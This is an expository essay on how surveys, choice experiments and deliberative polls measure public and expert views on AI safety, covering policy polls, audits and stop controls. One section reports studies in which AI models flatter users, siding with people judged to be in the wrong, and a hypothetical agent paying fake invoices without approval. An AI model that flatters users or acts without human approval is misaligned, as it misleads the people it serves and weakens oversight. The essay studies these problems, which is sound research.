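Among all Americans, 64% worry about jobs, and a survey of daily users alone would understate that figure by 10 points. A survey of the heaviest users would be nearly right about the public's views on the government's role. In Meng's terms, the correlation between people's opinions and whether they answer differs from question to question, so a sample can be good for one purpose and useless for another. The heaviest users were also markedly less likely than other Americans to want AI development slowed or stopped, so a company's report of what its customers think about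 a pause may not reflect the public's view.

Anthropic suggests that using AI may calm people's fears, because they learn how to work with it and where it fails. But people who fear AI may also avoid it. Researchers could tell these effects apart by following non-users for a year or two and checking whether those who start using AI become less worried.

People who don't worry about a risk may still be exposed to it. About a third of Americans who didn't worry about becoming dependent on AI said that losing access tomorrow would seriously disrupt their lives, compared with about a fifth of those who did worry. A developer who designed protections against dependence only for people who ask for them would miss many of those who may need them most.

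Researchers and the public made similar forecasts about AI that can feel. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that it would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. In both groups, the median estimate of when the chance would reach 50% was 2050. Their disagreement about policy therefore can't come mainly from different expectations about timing. Part of it may come from different views of the danger, since 59% of the public but only 46% of researchers thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI systems. Researchers would also lose more from a ban, because it might stop their own work.

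Researchers and the public agreed more about AI's harms than their views of its benefits would suggest. O'Donovan and colleagues found that both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When asked what one thing worried them most, only 3% of researchers named risks to humanity's existence, and another 4% named keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that existential risks receive. It is good evidence that most researchers had a different top worry in 2024, but, like top-three lists, it leaves out people who take extinction seriously and worry even more about something else.

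For this survey, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, and 7.6% started the questionnaire. The analysis used 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the number invited. Researchers who feel strongly about AI's social effects may have been keener to reply, but nobody knows by how much. The study also compares researchers worldwide with the public of one country, the UK, although UK researchers didn't differ much from the rest.

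People who build AI also rank values differently from the people who will live with it. *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) uses data from a study by Jakesch and colleagues, in which 140 AI practitioners and several hundred Americans chose the five most important of 12 values. Both groups' top five included privacy, safety, transparency and accountability, but the practitioners' also included fairness, while the public's included performance, meaning how well the system works. When people rated values for particular uses, such as medicine and banking, both groups put privacy first. The public put safety next, while practitioners put fairness and human autonomy next. A company that consulted only its engineers would give safety a lower priority than the public does.

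### An expert consensus and its invitation list

Governments often prefer to ask specialists, who understand terms such as "model audit". In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to judge 50 possible practices for companies building *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Fifty-one experts replied. On average, 85% of them agreed with each practice and under 5% disagreed. Seven practices, including outside audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities, had 98% agreement.

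Non-response can't explain the majority support for outside audits. If 50 of the 51 people who replied favoured them and all 41 who didn't reply opposed them, 54% of those invited would still be in favour.

The invitation list matters much more. Schuett and colleagues chose sectors, then organisations, then people within them, and finally added some other individuals. They looked for people with a record of work on AGI safety and governance, and they admit the list probably favoured experts they knew. People usually enter this field because they think AGI is possible and dangerous, and that rules can help. Such a record is unlikely for a computer scientist who thinks AGI is a fantasy, a campaigner who wants the companies closed, or an economist who thinks audits mostly protect large firms from competitors. The 98% is therefore the level of agreement among people who already work on making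 AGI development safer. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that 98% of all people with relevant knowledge would agree.

The statements came from similar sources: the companies' own practices and plans, published proposals, and conversations with experts and colleagues. They were also abstract, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that more detail would have reduced agreement. For example, nearly everyone can support an outside audit when nobody has specified who pays the auditor or whether the auditor can block a release.

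About half of the respondents worked at AGI companies, and this mix affected the result. Company staff agreed with the 50 practices more than academics and people from civil society did. But they were less supportive of notifying a government before releasing a powerful model, giving it an average rating of 0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.5 among academics. With so few respondents, that gap could be due to chance. If it is real, inviting more academics would have moved notification up the ranking.

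A broader invitation list still produced majorities. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts, including specialists in infrastructure, elections, discrimination, and biological and other weapons. Depending on the kind of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that outside audits before release would effectively reduce it. The invitation list may not explain all of the drop from 98%, because these experts judged whether audits work, not whether companies should have them. Only 8% of the experts came from industry, so the survey included few company engineers who might know why an audit would fail.

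Schuett and colleagues suggest inviting safety engineers and people from aviation and nuclear power to future surveys. Researchers could also ask known critics of AGI safety research to nominate a third of the people invited. If the critics' nominees also supported outside audits, the consensus would be much harder to dismiss.

### Missing countries and languages

The British government surveyed people in nine countries, none of them in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. OpenAI's participants came from 19 countries but had to read English, which in many places favours educated people and city dwellers. O'Donovan and colleagues also used only English in their survey of researchers. Their respondents included 714 people working in 47 low- and middle-income countries, but 60% of those people were in China or India, leaving fewer than 300 in the other 45 countries.

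Because of these gaps, a questionnaire can miss some requirements entirely. For example, a farmer in Malawi might ask a chatbot in Chichewa how much pesticide to use. If the chatbot is much less reliable in Chichewa than in English, the farmer needs it to say so before giving a dose. English speakers rarely meet this problem, so few would think to raise it.

Anthropic held its interviews in 70 languages, which helps, but only people with a Claude account and an invitation could take part. For a product sold worldwide, 200 interviews in villages where people share a few phones would probably reveal more new safety problems than another 80,000 with account holders.

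### Can simulated respondents fill the gaps?

Some companies now use a language model to estimate what people missing from a survey would say, a practice called *silicon sampling*. They give the model a profile, such as a 58-year-old nurse in rural Ohio, and ask it to answer the survey as that person. They repeat this with thousands of profiles and count the answers. The method costs little and doesn't depend on people agreeing to take part.

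Simulated answers have performed poorly where researchers could check them. According to Pew's *Q&A*, many studies have found that they stereotype groups, represent Democrats better than Republicans and understate how much people disagree. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, concludes that simulated answers can vary less than human ones and can't replace human samples for estimating how common something is or how groups differ. Stakeholder surveys about AI are usually meant to estimate these things.

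Yamani and colleagues gave language models the same list of 12 values, without asking them to answer as anyone in particular. The eight most consistent models chose the same top five as the AI practitioners. Their full rankings correlated at 0.69 to 0.88 with the practitioners' but only 0.37 to 0.53 with the American public's. This suggests a particular danger for AI safety, because a company that surveyed such a model instead of the public might mostly get back the priorities of people like its own staff. The values the models favoured in the abstract also often didn't match the software requirements they ranked highest.

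A detailed profile might correct this. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes an earlier study in which models told to imitate a demographic group gave answers only modestly closer to that group's. The paper proposes adding people's attitudes and moral views to the profile. That may well work better, but this information has to come from surveys of real people, so the method can't stand in for people nobody has surveyed, such as the farmer in Malawi.

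Most of these tests used models that are now old, and newer ones may imitate people more accurately. Their accuracy would still be hardest to check for people who are rarely surveyed, where simulation would be most useful. Researchers can compare simulated Americans with thousands of existing polls, but they would have to survey Malawian farmers to check simulated ones.

Simulated respondents have a modest use before a survey begins. A pollster can test a draft questionnaire on a few hundred of them to find questions that are confusing or always get the same answer, and save the budget for surveying people who are hard to reach.

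## Trade-off experiments and what people choose in practice

People can easily support safer AI when they don't have to give anything up for it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, but the question didn't specify how long the delay would be. To find out how much people would give up, researchers can ask them to choose between options that each have a drawback, or observe how they spend their own money and time.

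### How choices between packages reveal a trade-off

In a *conjoint experiment*, respondents choose between two packages whose features a computer has picked at random, then get a new pair. On average, packages with a given feature are otherwise similar to those without it, so the difference in how often people choose them shows how much the feature affects the choice.

Suppose the packages are two versions of the invoice agent. Either outside experts or only the vendor's staff have tested each one, and it goes on sale today or in a year. If people choose agents with outside testing 65% of the time and the others 35%, outside testing raises an agent's chance of being chosen by 30 percentage points. If they choose agents on sale today 55% of the time and delayed ones 45%, a year's delay lowers that chance by 10 points. On average, then, people would accept a year's delay to get outside testing.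 If each further year lowered the chance by as much as the first, they would accept a delay of up to three years.

In such a design, respondents can't agree with everything, because choosing one package means rejecting the other. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) compares ethical principles using a closely related method, the discrete choice experiment, and argues that forcing this choice makes the results more reliable than those of other methods that ask people for their preferences.

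But a positive effect doesn't prove that most people want the feature. Suppose four people in ten always choose the agent with outside testing. The other six slightly prefer an agent without it, but they care more about the release date and consider testing only when both dates are the same. When just one agent in a pair has outside testing, these six choose it a quarter of the time. The tested agent therefore wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% of such pairs, although most people would rather skip the testing.

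### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published a large conjoint experiment in July 2026. The survey firm Dynata had recruited 14,239 adults from online panels in seven countries the previous December. Each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

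- They would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either governments or technology firms would develop them.
- They would apply either nationally or internationally.

Overall, a proposal was 12.5 percentage points more likely to win if its purpose was safety. This understates how often safety beat innovation, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often the safety proposal won when the purposes differed.

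| Country | Effect of a safety purpose | Safety's share against innovation |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 22 points | 70% |
| Germany | 21 | 68% |
| US | 17 | 65% |
| South Africa | 14 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9 | 58% |
| India | 3 | 53% |
| China | 1 | 51% |
| All seven | 12.5 | 61% |

The effects in India and China could be due to chance. The other two features mattered much less. People preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, by about 3 points each, though Chinese respondents favoured governments by 10 points and national rules by 4. The safety effect was 8.5 points smaller among managers and professionals with degrees and high incomes than among people with none of these advantages. These managers and professionals probably have more say over AI policy.

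About 39% of respondents failed a trap question that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and respondents chose the first proposal 56% of the time. Neither problem seems to have caused the result, because the effects were slightly larger among those who passed the trap question and safety appeared equally often in both positions.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation, doesn't match what citizens, including Americans, want. The experiment supports the direction of this conclusion, but it didn't tell respondents how much they would give up for safety. They read a short text about benefits and risks before each set of choices, so they knew only that something like productivity was at stake. A minister still can't tell whether voters would accept a safety rule that delayed a new medicine by two years. Adding the length of the delay as a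 fourth feature would have helped to answer that.

### Bids that cost real money

Some recent studies do attach prices, mostly to AI products. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people how much they would hypothetically pay for AI agents that help with different parts of life. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work and $2 for emotional support. People who trusted AI more were more likely to name a price above zero, but among those who did, greater trust was not clearly linked to a higher price.

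In other experiments, people bid money for access to AI. In *PRISM-X*, participants talked to four AI models and then bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers picked one model at random. Anyone whose bid at least matched the cost of providing it bought the subscription at cost, and everyone else bought nothing. Since the bid doesn't affect the price, participants do best by bidding what the subscription is worth to them. Someone who values it at £3 but bids £5 may have to pay £4, and someone who values it at £3 but bids £2 may miss a chance to buy at £2.50. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used the same method with an unreliable AI tool. Participants bid for the right to use it on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded.

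*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) comes closest to pricing a safety feature. Its participants bid for a label that identified AI systems with poor data security, and having the label removed that risk from the next round of the experiment. Researchers could price the stop control in a similar way. They could give people an account with real money in it and an agent that sometimes pays fake invoices, then let them bid for a version of the agent they can halt.

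This works only for protection that a person can buy individually. Nobody can sell one participant a lower risk of an AI catastrophe, because any reduction would protect everyone else too.

### Lessons from valuing the environment

Economists met the same difficulty with oil spills. People may care about a coastline they will never visit, but their purchases don't show how much. *Contingent valuation* estimates this by asking people what they would pay to protect the coastline. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, a survey for the state estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Exxon sponsored research that found the method unreliable, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel of experts to assess the method.

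Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, took two objections particularly seriously, one of which was *hypothetical bias*, the tendency of people to promise more than they pay. In a study about protecting two rivers in Montana, a larger share of people said they would contribute than actually did in another group that was given the chance. Among those who contributed or said they would, the amounts were similar in both groups. If AI safety follows the same pattern, polls will exaggerate how many people would accept a cost more than how much each of them would accept.

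The other objection was *insensitivity to scale*. In one study, people offered as much to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. Critics suspected that respondents were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, whatever its size.

Arrow and colleagues concluded that a survey could still be reliable enough to be a court's starting point in assessing damages if it met strict conditions. These included a random sample, preferably interviewed in person. The table applies some of the other conditions to a law requiring outside tests of AI models.

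| Condition | Example for AI testing |
|---|---|
| Ask for a vote at a stated price | "Would you vote for this law if it cost your household $40 a year?" |
| Mention other uses of the money | Point out that $40 spent on this can't go on food or flood defences |
| Describe what the money buys | State which models the law covers and how far the risk would fall |
| Allow people not to answer, and ask everyone why | Separate "it isn't worth $40" from "the companies should pay" |
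| Test sensitivity to scale | Tell one group that the risk falls from 10% to 9%, and another that it falls from 10% to 1% |

None of the national polls on AI described earlier comes close to meeting these conditions.

Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, argued that such surveys also have to pass an adding-up test. If people would pay $30 for outside testing and, once they had that, another $20 for a stop control, they should pay about $50 for both. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed, and considered the method unfit for assessing damages or weighing a policy's costs against its benefits.

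Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, replied that the bird study was flawed because it described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", which made the programmes sound alike. When another researcher compared 1% with 10%, people offered considerably more for the larger number. Carson had also found 30 tests in which people responded to scale. In one experiment, students failed the adding-up test even with coffee and pizza, which they bought all the time.

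Carson also disputes that surveys generally exaggerate. Across 616 comparisons, survey values averaged 89% of those that economists inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travel to fish. He cites an analysis by Murphy and colleagues in which the median purely hypothetical offer was 1.35 times the real payment, with a few much larger gaps. But he argues that people answer more carefully when they believe that the survey may influence a decision and that they would have to pay.

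Both sides had interests in the dispute. Carson led the economic part of the government's damage assessment for the Exxon Valdez spill, and *Contingent Valuation Surveys* notes that Diamond and Hausman testified to the NOAA panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies. Carson's evidence shows that insensitivity to scale isn't inevitable, but it is less reassuring about AI surveys because the 616 comparisons concern things like recreation, where stated values can be checked against behaviour. Carson also concedes that people often misunderstand low-probability risks, and many estimates of extinction risk are low.

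*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner acting in everybody's interest would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of extinction from AI. Hardly any household would volunteer that much. People might doubt the 10%, care less about the distant future than the model assumes, or not take in the size of the risk. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with a survey that gives everyone the same risk.

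Hypothetical bias also matters to companies that train models on people's ratings. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) had people state how much they would pay to get a better AI response instead of a worse one. It didn't charge them, and it cites Murphy and colleagues as evidence that real and hypothetical offers are fairly similar. The comparisons between responses would still hold if everybody exaggerated by 35%, but a few people who exaggerated wildly would have far too much influence on the model.

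### Safer cars for other people

People can also want a safety property in everyone else's product but not in their own. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about self-driving cars that must kill either their passenger or pedestrians. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people said it would be more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

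The Moral Machine website asked visitors to judge self-driving car dilemmas as onlookers, whereas Bonnefon and colleagues also asked people to imagine themselves as buyers. In one of their surveys, people pictured themselves in the car with a family member or another companion and rated how likely they were to buy it. The median rating was 19 out of 100 for a car that would sacrifice them to save more lives, and 50 for one that would always protect them.

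These preferences can be consistent, because each person is safest in a car that protects its passengers, on roads where all the other cars protect pedestrians. Economists call this a social dilemma, and the usual solution is a law that binds everybody. But most respondents didn't want that law, and their median likelihood of buying fell from 59 without such regulation to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could therefore lead to more deaths if it kept people in ordinary cars, which crash more often. They add that these were early reactions to a new issue and might not last.

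These surveys show that people give different answers as citizens and as customers. Nobody in them bought a car, so they don't compare what people say with what they do. People's answers could differ in the same way for AI agents. A business owner may want every company's agents to stop when a regulator orders it, and still buy the one that finishes the job. Her purchase would give the regulator reason to think a voluntary standard is likely to fail, but it wouldn't show that she was insincere about the rule.

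### Disliking flattery and choosing it

Sycophancy seems to produce a similar gap. In Anthropic's interviews, 10.8% of Claude users complained, unprompted, about AI that agrees too readily, but people who use such AI in experiments tend to like it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models with accounts of personal disputes from an internet forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who got the sycophantic model rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the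 relationship.

People still favour flattery after trying the alternatives. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic system, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

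More flattery doesn't always earn an AI higher ratings, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people using AI for everyday tasks gave the ordinary version the highest ratings for satisfaction and trust, followed by the flattering versions and then an objective one. Participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) compared an over-agreeable chatbot to a "yes man" and trusted it less, and ten complained that it agreed with them without adding evidence or counter-arguments.

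Those who complained to Anthropic and those who chose the flattering system were different people, so these results don't prove that people contradict themselves. The 45% who chose another system may include most of those who dislike flattery. Others may object to flattery in principle but not recognise it when they are the ones being flattered, since a reply that takes their side in a quarrel can seem perceptive. In either case, a developer who trains a model on ratings will reward such replies.

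### Choices can mislead too

The 500 people could choose a system that flattered them, a neutral one or one that challenged them, but not one that was as understanding as the first and as honest as the third. The reasons they gave suggest that many would have chosen such a system, so it would be a mistake to conclude that people's choices show what they really want and their complaints are just talk.

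Real markets restrict choices further. An office worker uses whichever agent her employer bought. A student may dislike how a free chatbot handles his data but be unable to afford another. Someone who clicks "allow" on every request an agent makes may have stopped reading the requests, so his clicks aren't evidence that he wants the agent to have those powers. Buyers also can't choose to pay for safety if they can't tell which products are safer, which is why *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* had to offer its participants a label. Carson makes the related point that economists expect survey answers to be free of mistakes that shoppers make every day.

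When people's answers conflict with their choices, researchers can look for the cause. A week after people chose the flattering system, researchers could show them a transcript, point out where the system took their side in a quarrel without good reason, and let them choose again. If they switched, their first choice wasn't their considered preference. If they chose the same system again, the developer would have better grounds for thinking they want it, but this wouldn't justify ignoring the other person in the quarrel.

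Researchers often have no behaviour to observe for risks that everyone shares. No customer can buy a world in which advanced AI stays under human control, so sales figures can't be used to estimate how much people would give up for it. Carson argues that refusing to use surveys in such cases amounts to valuing the thing at zero. Even an imperfect question that states a price is better than that.

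## Surveys that inform people first or let them deliberate

Some researchers inform people before asking what they want, to get closer to their considered preferences. They either include a briefing in a questionnaire that takes about 20 minutes or bring people together for a weekend of reading, discussion and questions to experts.

### A briefing inside the questionnaire

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is one of the shorter questionnaires. The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, gave it online to 1,202 American adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents first read what AI is, who uses it and what benefits people expect from it, such as new medicines. They said how much they had heard about these developments, then read about the dangers, from biased decisions to programs that humans can't control. They also read that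 some experts think the fear of uncontrollable programs is exaggerated.

Next, respondents read a proposal about programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or insurance cover for medical treatment. Each new program would have to pass a test before general use. The government or an approved outside body would check whether the program follows the law, keeps data secure and avoids bias. Respondents then read five arguments for the proposal, each followed by one against, and rated how convincing each argument was.

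| Argument for testing | Found it convincing | Argument against | Found it convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% | It should act only on clear evidence, because caution costs money and slows innovation | 60% |
| Companies racing to market cut corners on safety | 84% | The industry already tests its products and moves faster than government | 64% |
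| A program wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud | 84% | Existing laws already make companies liable for harm | 62% |
| Health insurers used programs designed to reject claims | 82% | Companies that harm customers lose them | 59% |
| Many programs treat minorities, women and older people worse | 77% | Officials could build their own political bias into the tests | 69% |

Finally, respondents saw the proposal again, rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 10, and said whether they favoured or opposed it. Of all respondents, 79% favoured it and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents.

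The first argument for testing convinced 83% of respondents and the first argument against it convinced 60%, so at least 43% found both convincing. Some of them may just agree with whatever they read, but others presumably recognised that testing has drawbacks and wanted it anyway. Their answers are probably closer to considered preferences than most poll answers.

The 79% support in the final vote looks a little firmer than it was. On the scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% of people rated the proposal above 5, so at least 9 of those 79 percentage points came from people who found it just tolerable at best.

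Experts from each side of the debate checked the survey's background text for balance, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But it compared the testing of AI to the testing of new drugs twice before respondents reached any argument. Most people probably want the government to test drugs, so this comparison favours the proposal. A briefing that compared AI programs to office software, which companies sell without official approval, might have produced less support.

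### Support with and without a briefing

Before the briefing, the questionnaire asks only how much people have heard, not what they think of any policy, so its results can't show what the information changed. Support for testing, for example, might have been 60% or 95% before the briefing.

Surveys from other years help a little. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey that the Program for Public Consultation ran in February 2024. It again briefed respondents before asking them any policy question. Its questionnaire (Program for Public Consultation, 2024) introduced the testing proposal in the same words as the 2025 one. The Program's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) adds a third national survey.

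| | February 2024 | July–August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 3,610 registered voters | 1,202 adults | 2,509 adults |
| Briefing | Yes | Yes | Apparently none |
| Government test before use | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of programs in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| New federal agency for AI | 74% | Not asked | 80% |
| Treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 77% | Not asked | 77% |
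| Treaty to ban autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 79% |

The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026) prints the questions for a related survey of competitive states and districts. Respondents got a short description of each proposal, without a briefing or any arguments, and said whether they favoured or opposed it. The national survey seems to have used the same questions.

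Support for testing was thus almost the same with and without a briefing, and support for a treaty on large-scale AI was exactly the same. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the 2026 surveys included only policies that had won support from both parties in earlier surveys with briefings. This selection would have excluded any policy that people like until they hear the arguments against it, so the similar results don't show that informing people makes little difference.

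The short questions weren't neutral either. They described testing as a way to ensure that programs follow regulations, protect data and avoid bias, but didn't mention any drawbacks. Support for the federal agency was 6 points higher in 2026 than in 2024. Arguments against a new agency may have reduced support in 2024, or two years of news about AI may have increased it. The Program could find out by giving a random half of its next sample the short questions and the other half the full briefing.

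Support for testing ranged from 71% to 85% across the 39 samples from the competitive states and districts. Some of these samples had only about 400 people, so chance could explain much of that range.

The 2024 question about a treaty is unusually relevant to advanced AI. Respondents read that some experts feared programs that humans couldn't control, and that others called this fear unrealistic. They then considered a treaty with rules to ensure that human operators can always shut down large-scale AI programs, and with an international agency to inspect them. The 77% who favoured the treaty had therefore read both sides of an argument about a real safety property, human control. But the treaty also covered hacking and "major unintended and problematic consequences", so the result doesn't show how many people wanted the shutdown rule. The 2026 version didn't mention shutdown.

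### How a deliberative poll works

A *deliberative poll* surveys people before and after briefing and moderated discussion to measure what changed. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first such poll in the UK in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). His Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University now runs these polls around the world. *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, from the lab's parent centre, Stanford CDDRL, argues that deliberation produces more considered feedback because people have to weigh a complex issue instead of giving a "knee-jerk reaction".

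*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a large example from October 2023. Meta, which owns Facebook, worked with the lab to find out how people wanted AI chatbots to treat their users. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US, and 5,476 said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and put the other 1,502 in a *control group*, which answered the same surveys but didn't deliberate. In the end, 1,545 people took part and 1,108 controls completed the final survey.

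The participants received background material on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against, which an advisory committee had checked. They discussed the proposals by video over a weekend, in groups of ten. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet people to talk, stepping in when someone was rude and moving the group through the agenda. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views, who answered them in sessions for all participants.

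The control group helps separate the effect of deliberation from that of outside events. Suppose support for a stop control on AI agents rises from 60% to 72% among participants, but also rises from 60% to 65% in the control group because an agent's expensive mistake was in the news that weekend. Deliberation then accounts for about 7 of the 12 points.

That calculation assumes both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In Meta's forum, 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the controls finished. People willing to give up a weekend may be more open to new arguments than people who only fill in a second survey, so part of the difference between the groups could come from who stayed in each.

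### What participants wanted from chatbots and agents

The share of participants who thought AI's impact was positive rose in all four countries, from 50% to 54% in the US, from 56% to 61% in Germany, from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 78% to 82% in Brazil. These figures show only how participants' views changed, without comparing them with the control group.

Participants in Meta's forum also learned about the drawbacks of chatbots, which counts against the suspicion that the forum was an advertisement for Meta's products. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the US. The views of people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't also generally moved closer together.

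Participants' experience of using AI may also have influenced their answers. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71%, so some apparently tried a chatbot for the first time because of the event. Participants also spent a weekend with software that moderated their discussions, and may have liked it. Comparing them with a control group that stayed at home can't separate the effects of these experiences from those of the briefing and the discussion.

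Many opinions barely changed. The lab argues that these are also considered judgements, because participants kept them after hearing the counter-arguments. That is reasonable, and a good reason to report the final level of support as well as the change.

Two later forums covered AI agents. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarises one that Meta and the lab held in October 2024, with about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey and about 1,000 controls. Most participants wanted transparency, consent and secure data. They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks by themselves if users couldn't see what was happening. They also wanted agents to remember users' past behaviour only if users opted in. As in the previous year, some views became more favourable to AI, and fewer people agreed, for example,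 that more proactive agents are intrusive.

In November 2025, 503 people in the US and India took part in a forum on AI agents that Meta organised with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, Microsoft, PayPal and other companies. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about using them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to those uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Both summaries describe these preferences without percentages, so readers can't tell whether a narrow majority or nearly everyone held them.

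The wish for final approval is specific enough to become a requirement. An inspector could give the invoice agent a hundred bills and check whether it pays any without human approval. The inspector would also need to know whether people read what they approve.

### A national poll on Colorado's AI law

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab also held a national poll on AI regulation in October 2025, described in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. It had 202 participants from across the US and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants considered proposals from Colorado's law on AI that makes decisions about consumers, including its use in workplaces, healthcare and housing. The law dealt with systems that predict and decide, such as a program that screens job applicants, but not with generative AI, so the poll provides little evidence of how people want the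 most advanced systems to behave.

The lab's web page on the poll leaves figures for changes in opinion to a separate report. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference between participants and controls is about 9 points nationally and 18 points in Colorado, if about half of each group holds an opinion at the end. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers would reduce these margins, but the Colorado groups would still be too small to detect modest changes.

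Colorado has since narrowed its law. Companies that use these systems no longer have to adopt a detailed risk management policy or complete a lengthy impact assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The participants' reasoning still has value, but a legislator would need to check which of their judgements still apply.

### Three objections to deliberative polls

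Whoever writes the briefing can influence the result. Unlike a fixed questionnaire, Fishkin's method lets participants question experts, who disagree with one another, about whatever the briefing left out. An advisory committee also checks the material. These precautions seem good, but the organisers still set the agenda. All 38 proposals in Meta's 2023 forum were about how chatbots should deal with users. A participant who concluded that companies should stop developing chatbots could say so in the discussion, but had no such proposal to rate.

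People who volunteer for a weekend of discussion may also differ from those who don't. Chang and colleagues, who include Fishkin, describe the participants as highly representative of their countries. They weighted the results by age, gender and education, and compared participants' attitudes before the event with the control group's. But the controls had also said they were interested in taking part, so comparing the two groups can't show how interested people differ from everyone else. Before the event, 60% of the American participants had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, which seems high for the general public less than a year after ChatGPT's release. YouGov had interviewed 10,868 people who weren't interested, and comparing their attitudes with the participants' would be a better test.

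Even a perfectly representative group stops being representative once it has deliberated, because the rest of the country hasn't read the briefing. Fishkin would say this is the purpose of the exercise. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) explains that he wants to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply.

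This reply is convincing as long as nobody presents the result as current public opinion. A minister who wants to know whether a rule on AI agents will be popular next month should use an ordinary poll. A deliberative poll is better for finding out whether people would accept the rule once they understood the reasons for it. Even if they would, the minister still has to explain those reasons to the millions of people who didn't take part.

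Fishkin has also proposed reducing this gap by letting many more people deliberate. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes "Deliberation Day", an idea he and Bruce Ackerman published in 2004. The whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. Finding enough human moderators would be difficult, so the paper examines whether software can moderate discussions with similar results. Without deliberation on that scale, a government acting on a deliberative poll relies on a few hundred people to represent everyone else.

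### Before and after a talk on extinction

Measuring people's opinions before and after an event doesn't show that they deliberated. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counter-arguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

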